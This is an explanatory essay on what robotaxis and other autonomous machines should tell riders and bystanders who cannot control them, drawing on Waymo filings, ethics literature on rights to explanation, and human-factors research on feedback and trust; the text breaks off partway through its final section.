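# What Autonomous Machines Should Tell People Who Cannot Intervene

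## Who is affected without control, and what a machine can tell them

A robotaxi is a taxi driven entirely by software, which uses cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Customers order one with a phone app, and nobody sits in the driver's seat. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest such service in the United States. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing to a California regulator that contains the company's passenger safety plan, reports more than 450,000 paid rides a week across four states.

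Riders in autonomous cars have no part in the driving, and neither do the pedestrians and cyclists nearby, but their safety and some of their time depend on what the car does. Researchers have studied which signals machines should give such people, mostly for cars and pedestrians and much less for delivery robots and other machines. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, collected 620 publications, most from 2018 or later, on how automated vehicles communicate with people outside them.

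### A robotaxi stops in mid-block

Suppose a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane, halfway down a block, with a rider in the back seat. A pedestrian at the kerb wants to cross in front of it, and a cyclist has come up behind it.

The car may be yielding to the pedestrian, about to let the rider out at their destination, waiting for a remote worker to answer its software, or broken down. These situations look the same from the kerb but call for different responses. Crossing is reasonable if the car is yielding, but a bad idea if the remote worker's answer is about to set it moving. The cyclist can pass a broken-down car with ordinary care, but a door may open in the cyclist's path if the car is letting someone out. The rider should stay inside during a short pause. If the car will not move again, whether the rider is better off outside depends on the traffic.

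All three are affected persons, meaning people whose safety, time or interests depend on what the system does and who are not responsible for overseeing it. The pedestrian and the cyclist are also bystanders because, unlike the rider, they did not choose to use the system.

The rider has by far the most options of the three. In a Waymo, the rider can wait, change the destination, ask the car to pull over or pull ahead a short distance, sound the horn, call the company's support staff or dial 911 from the app. In the company's newer Ojai cars, the rider can also ask Google's Gemini assistant to pull over, according to Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026). The pedestrian can wait, step out or walk round the back of the car, and the cyclist can wait or overtake, but neither has any controls for the car. Waymo typically answers riders' calls and chats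 within 60 seconds. Everyone else gets a contact form on its website and a first follow-up within 24 hours, which is of little use to someone at the kerb.

None of the three can steer, brake or correct the software when it makes an error. The pedestrian can keep the car stopped by standing in front of it, but only if the car has detected the pedestrian, and the pedestrian does not know whether it has.

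### Why a pull-over button is not oversight

A person has an oversight role if their job includes watching a system and they have the means to correct or stop it. The safety driver who sits behind the wheel while a company tests its cars has this role. A rider with a pull-over button has neither the job of watching the car nor the means to correct or stop it.

California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January 2026 text of the state's new rules for automated vehicles, defines a passenger as an occupant who "has no role in the operation of that vehicle" while the automation is engaged. A passenger may summon the car and enter a destination, but is not responsible for monitoring it.

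The button changes the goal of the trip but leaves the driving to the software. After a rider presses it, the software looks for a place to stop, taking into account parking law, open kerb space, other road users and congestion, and stops the car when it finds one. If the software has not detected a cyclist alongside, a safety driver who sees the cyclist can brake, but a rider who presses the button is asking that same software to move towards the kerb. In the mid-block scene, the button does nothing if the car has broken down.

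SAE International, the engineering society whose levels 0 to 5 of driving automation the industry uses, also lets passengers request a stop. Robotaxis without a safety driver are Level 4, which means that within set conditions the system does all the driving and brings itself to a safe stop. According to the summary of user roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 4 passenger does not have to drive or work out whether or how to reach that stop, but may request it. This stop is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which an automated vehicle performs when it cannot continue, usually by pulling over or stopping where it is.

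A help button lets the rider talk to a person. Waymo's support agents have live information about the trip and can pass a problem on to other teams, but any power to act stays with the company's staff.

How much power those staff have is disputed. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers, for example by suggesting a way round an obstruction. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the assistants do not continuously monitor any car and that the software can reject their advice. About 70 assistants are on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

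Standards bodies distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. In an example from SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a person who carries out a passing manoeuvre from afar is driving, while a person who sends instructions so that the car can carry it out by itself is assisting. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance but includes giving information to occupants and other road users. A remote assistant can therefore be a source of messages for all three people in the scene.

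Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that remote assistants are not just advisers but drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. Some of the evidence in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, supports this view. A Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, and the software's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent this. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's safety plan allows a specialist team to move a car remotely at very low speed over a very short distance, for instance from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

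It makes sense to classify a remote assistant as having an oversight role while handling a request, because the assistant is then looking at the scene and can change what the car does. Between requests, no remote assistant may be watching that car, so a rider would be wrong to assume that someone is following the whole trip.

Other people start as bystanders and take control for a few minutes. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer with special training who climbed into the front seat of a Waymo, took nearly a minute to disengage the system with the company's help, and drove the car into a parking garage.

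The rider in a car with a steering wheel is a harder case. SAE's scheme lets a Level 4 passenger ask the system to disengage and then take over as driver, which makes sense for a private car whose owner can drive. Waymo's Jaguars have steering wheels too, but the company tells riders not to touch them. Waymo's *In-car features* lists the screens, seats and windows as free to use and adds, "All other controls are off-limits." So "cannot intervene" means that the person has no accepted and practised way of intervening and no duty to, even if it is physically possible.

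### What goes missing with the driver

With a conventional taxi, the rider would ask the driver why they had stopped, the pedestrian would look for a nod or a wave, and the cyclist might see the driver's head turn towards the door mirror. Tran and colleagues note that removing the visible driver removes eye contact, gestures and other social signals that support trust.

Pedestrians still get most of their information from implicit communication, meaning cues in a vehicle's motion such as braking, stopping distance or edging forward. Motion is legible when it lets an observer infer the goal early and correctly. For example, a car that starts slowing well before the crossing is easier to read than one that brakes at the last moment. Early disguised-car studies, in which a hidden human drives a car that appears driverless, found that people largely go on reading these cues when they see nobody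 at the wheel.

A stationary car gives people hardly any motion to interpret, which is partly why the mid-block scene is awkward. To fill such gaps, designers have proposed external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are lights, displays or sounds on the outside of an automated vehicle that signal to people around it. The simplest is a marker lamp, which shows only that the automated driving system is in control. Mercedes-Benz has received approval for turquoise marker lamps, under rules that differ by country. Waymo puts icons on the sensor dome on its vehicles' roofs. Most robotaxis in China appear to have no dedicated external interface.

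### Six kinds of message

A message from the car can be about its current state, its next move, what it has detected, why it is behaving as it is, how sure the system is, or who is responsible for it. In this report, a status cue signals the car's state, such as driving itself, waiting or broken down. An intention cue signals what it is about to do, such as yield or pull away. A perception cue signals that it has detected a particular person or object.

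The table gives one example of each kind for each person in the scene. The entries that name Waymo are features the company describes in its safety plan, and the others are illustrations.

| Kind of message | Rider | Pedestrian at the kerb | Cyclist behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Screen text: "Stopped. Waiting for remote help." | Waymo's loudspeaker message "I can't move at the moment but help is on the way" | Hazard lights on a car that has broken down |
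| Intention | Waymo's notice that the car is looking for a safe spot to pull over | Waymo's pedestrian-yielding icon on the roof | Turn signal before the car pulls out again |
| Perception | Waymo's alert, as the rider opens the door, that a cyclist is approaching | A light on the roof that follows the pedestrian's position | A rear lamp that lights up when the system has detected a bicycle |
| Reason | Screen text: "A delivery van is blocking the lane." | A sign: "Passenger getting out" | Waymo's rear-facing icon for a stop to let a rider board |
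| Uncertainty | Screen text: "We don't yet know how long this will take." | A sign: "May move off at any time" | A warning lamp for dirty rear sensors, which may miss a bicycle |
| Who is responsible or can be reached | A button that calls the support staff | A phone number and a car number on the door | Waymo's name and state permit number on the bodywork, for a later complaint |

One signal can carry more than one kind of information. The boarding icon, for example, gives a reason and also implies a status. The kinds are still worth distinguishing, because a person can know one and badly need another. A marker lamp shows a pedestrian that software is in control, but not whether the car is about to move. Similarly, a perception cue shows that the system has detected the pedestrian, but the system may still not yield.

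In *Taming the eHMI jungle*, Dey, Habibovic and colleagues (2020) classified 70 proposed external interfaces by audience and message. Most of the design effort had gone into telling pedestrians what the vehicle intended to do. Sixty-four of the 70 interfaces addressed pedestrians, while only 16 addressed cyclists. Forty-five conveyed that the vehicle was yielding, and 16 had a separate signal that the automation was active. For messages about who goes first, the scheme has categories for intention, current action, advice, time left to cross, awareness of surroundings, path, danger zone and warning, but none for reasons, uncertainty or whom to contact.

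Their scheme also separates two ways of wording a message. A vehicle-state message, which much of the literature calls allocentric, describes the vehicle ("stopping"). An instruction message, usually called egocentric, tells the other person what to do ("walk"). Twenty-nine per cent of the concepts gave advice or instructions, which Dey and colleagues flag as an ethical and legal worry. In the mid-block scene, "walk" sounds like a claim about the whole street, including the cyclist who may be about to overtake, while "stopping" describes only the car. Describing only the car does not entirely remove the problem, however, since a pedestrian can read even a plain statement that the car is yielding as a request to cross.

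### Information and reassurance

Here, information means a message that makes the receiver's beliefs about the system more accurate, and reassurance means a message meant to lower worry. A message can be both, because the first definition depends on its effect and the second on its purpose.

Take two texts that might appear in front of the rider in the stopped car:

- "A delivery van is blocking the lane. The car is working normally, and a remote worker is checking a way round."
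- "Relax. Everything is under control."

If the van text is true, it may calm the rider and also lets them rule out a breakdown. "Everything is under control" can only calm them. An operator could show it during a routine pause, a long wait for remote help or a complete failure, so the rider can't tell from it which is happening. Calming the rider is still useful, because a frightened rider may climb out into moving traffic.

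Wording can also blur the two. On an older help page about its roadside staff, Waymo tells riders, "We monitor all of our active cars." Automatic diagnostics could make that true, but many riders will picture a person watching, and the company's 2026 account of remote assistance rules out continuous human monitoring. A literally true sentence that leaves someone with a less accurate belief than before is not information in the sense used here.

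Information should help riders reach calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. Trust above that level is overtrust. Good information should raise a nervous rider's trust and lower an overconfident rider's, whereas reassurance alone only raises trust.

More than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to an Associated Press report that Newsday carried in April 2026. One passenger's screen read: "Driving system malfunction. Staff are expected to arrive in 5 minutes." The notice was right about the malfunction, which was useful to know, but nobody came in five minutes. The passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and got out alone. Other passengers were afraid to leave because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring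 road, with traffic passing on both sides. For them, the arrival time was the most important part of the message because it directly affected whether to stay in the car.

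## Moral arguments for informing people who cannot intervene

Informing people about a machine they cannot correct or stop can seem pointless. No message on the screen would have enabled the passengers stranded in Wuhan to restart their cars.

People who cannot intervene can still use information. They can change their own conduct, decide whether to use the service, complain afterwards, or understand what someone else is doing to them. Each use supports an argument for informing them. Philosophers developed much of the reasoning for other cases, such as lending and welfare decisions, and some of it applies to cars better than the rest.

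### Self-protection

1. People in and around a robotaxi can still decide whether to cross, overtake, stay seated or get out.
2. Which of these is safe depends on the car's state and its next move, which they often cannot work out for themselves.
3. The operator has this information or can get it cheaply.
4. Anyone who puts others at risk and can cheaply help them avoid harm should do so.

So the operator should tell people what they need to know to protect themselves.

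In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) defends a similar idea for institutions such as employers and welfare offices. Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to adjust their behaviour to the rules. Some of this happens before a decision is made. For example, a loan applicant who knows how a bank weighs debt can pay some off before applying. To plan in this way, people need causal explanations of what tends to bring about the outcome they want. A pedestrian needs to know much less, only whether the car will stay where it is.

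In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a law requiring autonomous systems to be hard to mistake for anything else and to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The name refers to Alan Turing and to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. For cars, Walsh suggests special number plates or a flashing magenta light. He argues that other drivers could then count on an autonomous car to stop when the lights change, to slow down at a diversion, and not to pull out aggressively at a four-way intersection. In fog, they would not need to leave a larger gap behind it, because its radar can detect whether the road ahead is clear.

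The fog example also shows the argument's main weakness, that people may draw the wrong conclusion from a message and act on it. A driver who follows more closely because the car in front has radar will be in danger if that car brakes hard, whether for a real obstacle or a false detection. All of Walsh's examples except the diversion assume that the software performs well, and a magenta light does not show that it does. Walsh also observes that people readily overestimate computers' abilities, which makes the assumption riskier.

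This is a good objection to some cues but not to informing people in general. It doesn't apply to the diversion example, because a driver who expects the car to slow down will be more careful. It also doesn't apply to a signal that the car is about to pull away, since pedestrians will stay on the kerb if they believe it. Premise 2 concerns the car's state and next move, so the argument strongly supports intention cues and breakdown warnings but gives much weaker support to a marker lamp.

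### Choice

1. Riders can decline the service, and can often end a trip early.
2. Agreeing to a risk counts as consent only if the person roughly understands the risk.
3. Operators know things that would affect a sensible rider's decision, such as how long a stuck car usually waits for help.

So operators should tell riders these things before they book.

None of this applies directly to bystanders. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) sorts people by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decisions. One person can have several of these roles. In the mid-block scene, the rider is exposed to the risk, benefits from the trip and chose to book it. The cyclist is also exposed but benefits only indirectly, if at all, for example if robotaxis make the streets safer. The company's managers make decisions and benefit without having to be on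 that street.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) is sceptical about consent to digital services. Lazar argues that consent has moral force only if people have a reasonable alternative, and that nobody has the authority to accept burdens on behalf of others. By this argument, a rider who ticks a box in an app cannot accept a risk for a cyclist.

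The lack of alternatives is less of a problem for robotaxis now, because many riders could take a bus or a taxi with a driver instead. It would become a serious problem if robotaxis put those services out of business. It is already serious for some end users of other machines (the people those machines serve directly). For example, a care-home resident may have had no say in whether a robot brings their meals, because the home decided.

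A single notice at booking is also not enough, since nobody can list in advance everything that might stop a car. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, treat consent as an assurance of trust and argue that it therefore includes a right to an explanation afterwards. This fits a taxi ride well, because when the car stops mid-block, the rider faces a new choice between waiting and leaving, and what they read at booking may not help.

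The only real choice pedestrians and cyclists have is a political one, about whether their city or state should allow the service and on what terms. To make that choice, voters and officials need figures, including the ones on remote help that the companies withheld from Senator Markey's office.

### Redress

1. People whom a machine harms or treats unfairly should be able to complain and have mistakes corrected.
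2. They cannot do this if they do not know whose machine it was, or do not realise that something went wrong.
3. When there is no driver to ask, the operator holds most of this information.

So the operator should make its machines identifiable and explain what happened when there is reason to suspect a fault.

Vredenburgh uses the term "accountability" for this backward-looking part of self-advocacy, and illustrates it with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination against people with bipolar disorder and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants with the same evidence would not have known how to interpret it. They would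 have needed the employers' reasons for using the test.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no such right, because the explanations are superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people want. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. An investigator with access to a self-driving car's logs is probably much better at finding a fault than a cyclist with a paragraph of explanation from the company.

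For self-advocacy, an explanation has to be true and open to independent checking. Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that these demands conflict with accuracy where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go along. Self-advocacy alone therefore cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness and trust can justify one in particular cases. Driving is a mixed case. Traffic law fixes in advance whether a car should stop for a school bus, so an operator can give a checkable answer about that. The operator would find it much harder to give one about why the software judged a gap in traffic to be slightly too short.

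These objections do not apply to the more modest part of the redress argument. A victim needs to know which car was involved and whom to contact, and an investigator needs the logs. A company name and car number on the door identify the car without explaining its decisions or making its software less accurate.

General explanations can also be enough to correct individual mistakes. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent people notices to repay welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. According to Vredenburgh, public campaigns that explained this method allowed people to challenge their notices without a detailed account of their own case. Similarly, a robotaxi company could publish its rules for where a car may stop to let people out,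 and a cyclist who ran into an opening door could check whether the car had stopped where the rules allowed.

Vredenburgh also wants people to have free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, applicants received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document was missing. Pedestrians are in a similar position if they can only complain about a Waymo through a web form.

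### Respect

1. A robotaxi operator exposes people to risk and affects where they can walk and ride, and they cannot do the same to the operator.
2. Such one-sided power is compatible with treating people as equals only if they can find out who has it, what rules limit it and who authorised it.
3. They can find this out only if the operator gives an account of what it does.

So the operator should give an account even to people who can do nothing with it.

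This argument is the only one of the four that still applies when a message cannot affect anything the person does. Premise 1 follows Lazar's definition of power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. Premise 2 draws on Lazar's example of a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables at random. One of them orders you to pick up some litter but cannot prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

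Good safety statistics alone do not provide such an account. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a chemical factory with a gas leak. If the factory sends in the only competent repair worker, the worker has a 90 per cent chance of dying. If it releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a decision-maker who only counts deaths will send in the worker. Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse to send the worker because it would be unfair to that individual. Similarly, a city-wide fall in crashes does not show that the operator has treated a particular cyclist fairly.

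This argument may prove too much, because ordinary drivers also put cyclists at risk without explaining themselves to anyone. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers accept a right not to have others subject us to a risk of harm, but run into well-known puzzles when they try to define it. Hansson points out that if the right is strict, nobody may drive in a town where other people live. Exempting small probabilities does not easily solve this, because the theory of rights gives no principled place to draw the line. In other work, Hansson proposes that the right can be overridden if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. Ordinary traffic arguably qualifies, since most people who face its risks also travel by road.

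Robotaxis might qualify as well, but someone has to show that they do, which is why the duty to give an account matters here. Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community, and that they must be able to explain their decisions when asked but need not explain each one as they make it. The duty is most demanding when they use their power to govern, that is, to set and enforce the rules of an institution. A single car that edges into a crossing hardly governs anyone. A company's decision about how long its 3,000 cars will wait for pedestrians comes closer to governing, because many small effects add up and one group of engineers controls them all. On Lazar's view, the company should therefore explain its policy to the public or to a regulator, which it can do without putting a sign on each car's roof.

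Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using opaque automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Their examples are loans and parole, where somebody considers a particular person's case. A remote assistant who leaves a rider waiting for twenty minutes is in a somewhat similar position to those decision-makers, and it would be disrespectful not to tell the rider why. A pedestrian whom the software has detected as a moving shape has a weaker claim to this kind of consideration.

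### Human drivers, attention, cost and abuse

According to the "symmetry thesis" in *Explanation and agency*, people have a claim to an explanation when a decision significantly affects them and they do not understand it, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. This seems right, and it implies that robotaxis have no duty to give a running commentary, since human drivers do not give one. But human drivers do answer questions, exchange glances with pedestrians and give their names after a crash. By the same symmetry, an operator that removes the driver should replace whatever people relied on the driver for.

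Messages also take attention, and a cyclist in traffic has little to spare. They can shift responsibility too, if a company blames a pedestrian for missing a sign. Safety should therefore never depend on a message. The car still has to stop for a child who cannot read the sign and for a blind person who cannot see it. Vredenburgh accepts that people have other plans and cannot be expected to study every institution that affects them. This favours information that people can look up when they want it, such as a phone number on the door, and very few signals that everyone has to interpret on the spot.

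Vredenburgh asks whether the people who bear the cost of an arrangement could reasonably reject it. A painted car number easily passes this test. A staffed phone line for bystanders costs more, but Waymo already runs one for riders. Neither Vredenburgh nor Lazar asks for a technical account of how a neural network reached a particular output.

Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) note in *Algorithmic decision-making* that people often reserve the right to explanation for high-stakes decisions, as Vredenburgh does. That makes the right hard to apply to a stopped car, where the stakes may be a minute's delay until somebody opens a door.

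The most difficult objection is that people will abuse what they learn. A pedestrian who knows that the car has detected them and will stop can hold it up on purpose, which researchers have observed on real streets. For this kind of problem, Lazar proposes explaining sensitive systems to elected representatives in confidence. That could work for the detailed rules by which a car yields, but a yielding signal is useless unless the pedestrian can see it, so a designer has to accept some abuse or leave out the signal.

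Operators can also abuse the channel they use to inform riders. Hansson, Belin and Lundgren (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that digital information about routes and destinations can carry commercial and political messages to people in the car. Riders also learn to ignore a screen that mixes safety notices with advertisements.

### Which cues the arguments support

The table applies the arguments to riders, bystanders and a care-home resident whom a robot serves. The entries are examples of what each argument supports most clearly.

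| Argument | Rider | Bystander | Care-home resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Whether it is safe to get out, and whether the car will move again | Whether the car is about to move or has broken down | Whether the robot is about to move, and whether it can call for help after a fall |
| Choice | Before booking, what happens when a car gets stuck; during a stop, the likely wait | Public figures on incidents, for use in political decisions | That it is a machine, and how to ask for a person instead |
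| Redress | A trip record and the cause of any fault | Company name, car number and a contact who answers | A record of what the robot did, and who is responsible for it |
| Respect | The reason for a long stop, even if the rider can only wait | The fleet's general rules and who approved them | The home's reasons for using a robot |

Some of these duties may last longer than others. Walsh expects that society may repeal the red flag law once autonomous systems are common, as Britain repealed its own in 1896. This makes sense if the law's purpose is to warn people about unfamiliar behaviour. Walsh even suggests that human drivers may one day need a special plate, as learners do today. But people will still want to complain about robotaxis when every car is one, so familiarity does not weaken the case for a visible name and number, which is also why ordinary cars have kept their number plates.

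Whether a machine should explain its behavior also depends on whether the aim is to show respect or to protect people. Telling a rider who has been waiting for ten minutes that "a delivery van is blocking the lane" helps to show respect. The same text on the outside of the car does little to protect a pedestrian, who would be better off with only a signal that the car is about to move.

Information that protects one person can endanger another. A sign that the car cannot move helps the cyclist behind it, but at night a thief can also learn from it that the rider is stuck. Self-protection is therefore a reason to show the sign for the cyclist's sake and to hide it for the rider's. Hazard lights are a reasonable compromise, since they warn traffic without revealing whether anyone is inside or how long help will take.

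### When reassurance is permissible

A true message that calms people, such as the text about the delivery van, raises few problems. There is nothing wrong with hoping the rider will relax. If panic could send someone into moving traffic, the self-protection argument implies a duty to calm them.

Selective messages are harder to judge because every message leaves something out. The four arguments suggest that an omission is wrong if the missing fact would affect what the person does, chooses or complains about, or if it hides something the operator owes them an explanation for. Suppose a screen reads "Help is on the way" and the operator knows help will take forty minutes. The sentence is true, but the rider would plan differently if they knew about the delay. The operator may leave out the three routes the software rejected, because knowing them would make no difference to the rider.

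A correct reason can mislead in the same way. A van may be blocking the lane, but the car has stopped for so long because its software repeatedly fails to recognise parked vans. A rider who reads only about the van will expect no further trouble on the trip. Vredenburgh discusses the worry that simplified explanations can give people an illusion of understanding, which decision-makers can use to hide unfair decisions. Lazar likewise insists that an explanation must produce justified understanding, not just the feeling of understanding. Experimenters have tested whether explanations with no content still calm people. Even if they do, such explanations would not be an acceptable substitute for real ones.

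A kind lie is easiest to defend when a terrified passenger is stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road. If the screen shows a false promise that staff will arrive in two minutes, the passenger may stay inside and live. However, the operator can usually get the same result with the truth: "Stay in the car. Traffic is passing on both sides. We don't yet know when help will arrive." And if two minutes pass and nobody comes, the passenger has less reason to believe anything else on the screen, including the advice to stay inside. Vredenburgh argues more generally that false explanations are useless or harmful to people who act on them.

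If nothing true would keep the passenger in the seat, a support worker who lies on the spot is easy to forgive. But an operator that writes the false message in advance for its whole fleet has made a policy of deceiving its customers. Lazar's publicity requirement, that people must be able to check how others use power over them, counts against such a policy. The policy would work only if the operator kept it secret, because riders who knew about it would stop believing the messages.

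Walsh raises a case in which the truth may be of little practical use to the patient. Paro is a cuddly robot seal that carers have tried as a therapeutic tool for people with dementia, some of whom may take it for a real animal. Walsh concedes that robots which pretend to be human might make better companions for the elderly, although he favours a law against the pretence. Believing that the seal is alive is unlikely to harm a patient, but one who mistakes a robot for a nurse may rely on it to notice a fall, which is dangerous if it cannot. The respect argument still counts against deceiving a patient about the seal, because someone else has decided what the patient should believe. Carers can avoid much of the problem by offering the seal without claiming that it is alive and answering truthfully when a patient asks.

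## Human-factors theory: feedback, trust and readable motion

The moral arguments support telling people certain things but don't explain how a machine can communicate them. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, have spent decades on that problem. Most of the people they studied oversee machines, such as pilots and plant operators. Riders and pedestrians resemble these operators only in some ways, so applying the findings to them takes some care.

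### Machines that compensate in silence

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames such cases on poor feedback rather than too much automation. He asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands the controls either to an autopilot or to the first officer. Either way, the captain is no longer in control. But a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably mention it and wonder aloud why, whereas the autopilot made its corrections without reporting them.

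Norman also cites a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane came in too low at Cape Cod, and the first officer did not realise the captain was incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The captain hardly ever answered the first officer's callouts, so another silence did not alert the first officer.

Feedback also has to be noticeable. On another flight, fuel was leaking from one wing, and the autopilot kept the plane level by turning the control wheel in front of the pilots. The captain saw the turned wheel only after the second officer pointed out an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal simulator re-run, the second officer missed the wheel again, despite having read the report on the incident.

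A robotaxi rider is much like the captain with the silent autopilot. Suppose a sensor gradually fails over ten minutes and the car then stops in a traffic lane. An early notice that the trip may end soon would have let the rider ask to get out somewhere safer. The turned wheel is a warning for designers of external interfaces, since a small change to a roof icon doesn't help a pedestrian who is watching the wheels.

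Norman wants continual feedback, like the talk among a good cockpit crew, because operators may have to take over. Riders won't have to, so they don't need to hear about every small correction. Norman also writes that equipment that never failed would need no operator and therefore no feedback. That is true for operators but not for bystanders, because even a flawless robotaxi sometimes yields and sometimes goes first, and the pedestrian needs to know which it will do.

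### Surprises and the power to act on them

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list questions that pilots ask about their automated systems, including "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" The rider in the mid-block scene could ask all three. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

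- the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction;
- its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works;
- it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The first two conditions nearly always hold for people around a robotaxi, so feedback is the one designers can do most about. Airlines can also train their pilots, although training managers told Woods and Sarter they had too little time for it. One training manager said the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off, but that doesn't help a rider. Nobody trains pedestrians, so an external signal has to make sense to someone who has never seen it before.

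Crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when it flew through the altitude where they expected it to level off. A pedestrian who learns of a mistake from a vehicle's behaviour may already be in the road.

Woods and Sarter define observability by how much mental work people must do to extract meaning from data, not merely by whether the data is available. They recommend displays that highlight changes, show what should happen next, and let a pilot spot anything abnormal at a glance. A marker lamp does poorly by this standard, and a signal that appears just before the car moves would do better.

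They also argue that users who can see a machine's reasoning but cannot direct the machine are not much better off, because they may recognise a bad plan and still be unable to change it short of taking over. This seems to count against informing riders at all. The argument is convincing for pilots, who need the aircraft itself to follow the right path, but pedestrians only need to plan their own movements. A rider in a moving car on a freeway is closer to the pilot's situation but cannot take over. For that rider, information is useful mainly for planning, such as phoning ahead to say they will be late.

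*Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, calls for systems that keep users informed of the system's mode, intent, function and output, warn of failures, and allow manual override. Riders can benefit from most of this information, but they cannot use the override.

### Trust at the right level, in the right thing

Operators can also go wrong by trusting a machine too much or too little. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

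Lee and See add two requirements to calibration. Trust has good resolution if large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It has good specificity if it follows the capability of a particular function, or of the system at a particular moment. Somebody who trusts robotaxis about the right amount on average may still trust a particular one too much in heavy rain. A notice that rain is affecting the sensors improves specificity, while a company's overall safety record does not.

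Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of evidence on which people base their trust: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They define trust as an attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, so purpose gives bystanders different grounds for trust than it gives users. A robotaxi is supposed to help its rider get somewhere. The cyclist behind it may reasonably expect it not to hit them, but has less reason to expect it to save them time.

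Operators' trust falls after a fault and recovers gradually, and a small unpredictable fault can damage it more than a large constant one. Operators learn about a system by using it, so those who stop using it also stop learning about it. Pedestrians will continue to see robotaxis whether they trust them or not, but may still learn little about rare failures. If a yielding signal is wrong once in 1,000 encounters, and errors are independent, a person who meets 200 such cars has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing an error. Most people's experience would suggest that the signal is perfect. Published error rates could correct this impression, although few pedestrians will read them.

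Appearance can also distort trust. In studies that Lee and See review, cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a website more, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. An attractive animation of the street on a rider's screen might similarly raise trust even if the car detected cyclists poorly.

Other parts of the theory matter less for people who don't oversee the machine. Much of it concerns when an operator should switch automation on or off, whereas a rider mostly makes one decision, at booking. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it does almost everything, because the human supervisor becomes complacent. A robotaxi rider who falls asleep isn't neglecting a duty, but complacency is still dangerous for a pedestrian who stops checking whether the car is slowing down.

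### What it is doing, why, and what it expects

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army, divide what an operator needs to know about a robot or software agent into three levels:

1. What it is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. Why: its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account.
3. What it expects: the likely results, the chance of success and any uncertainty.

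With all three levels, the operator should be able to judge whether to intervene, but when time is short, the proposed action and its expected result may be enough. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust in general, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

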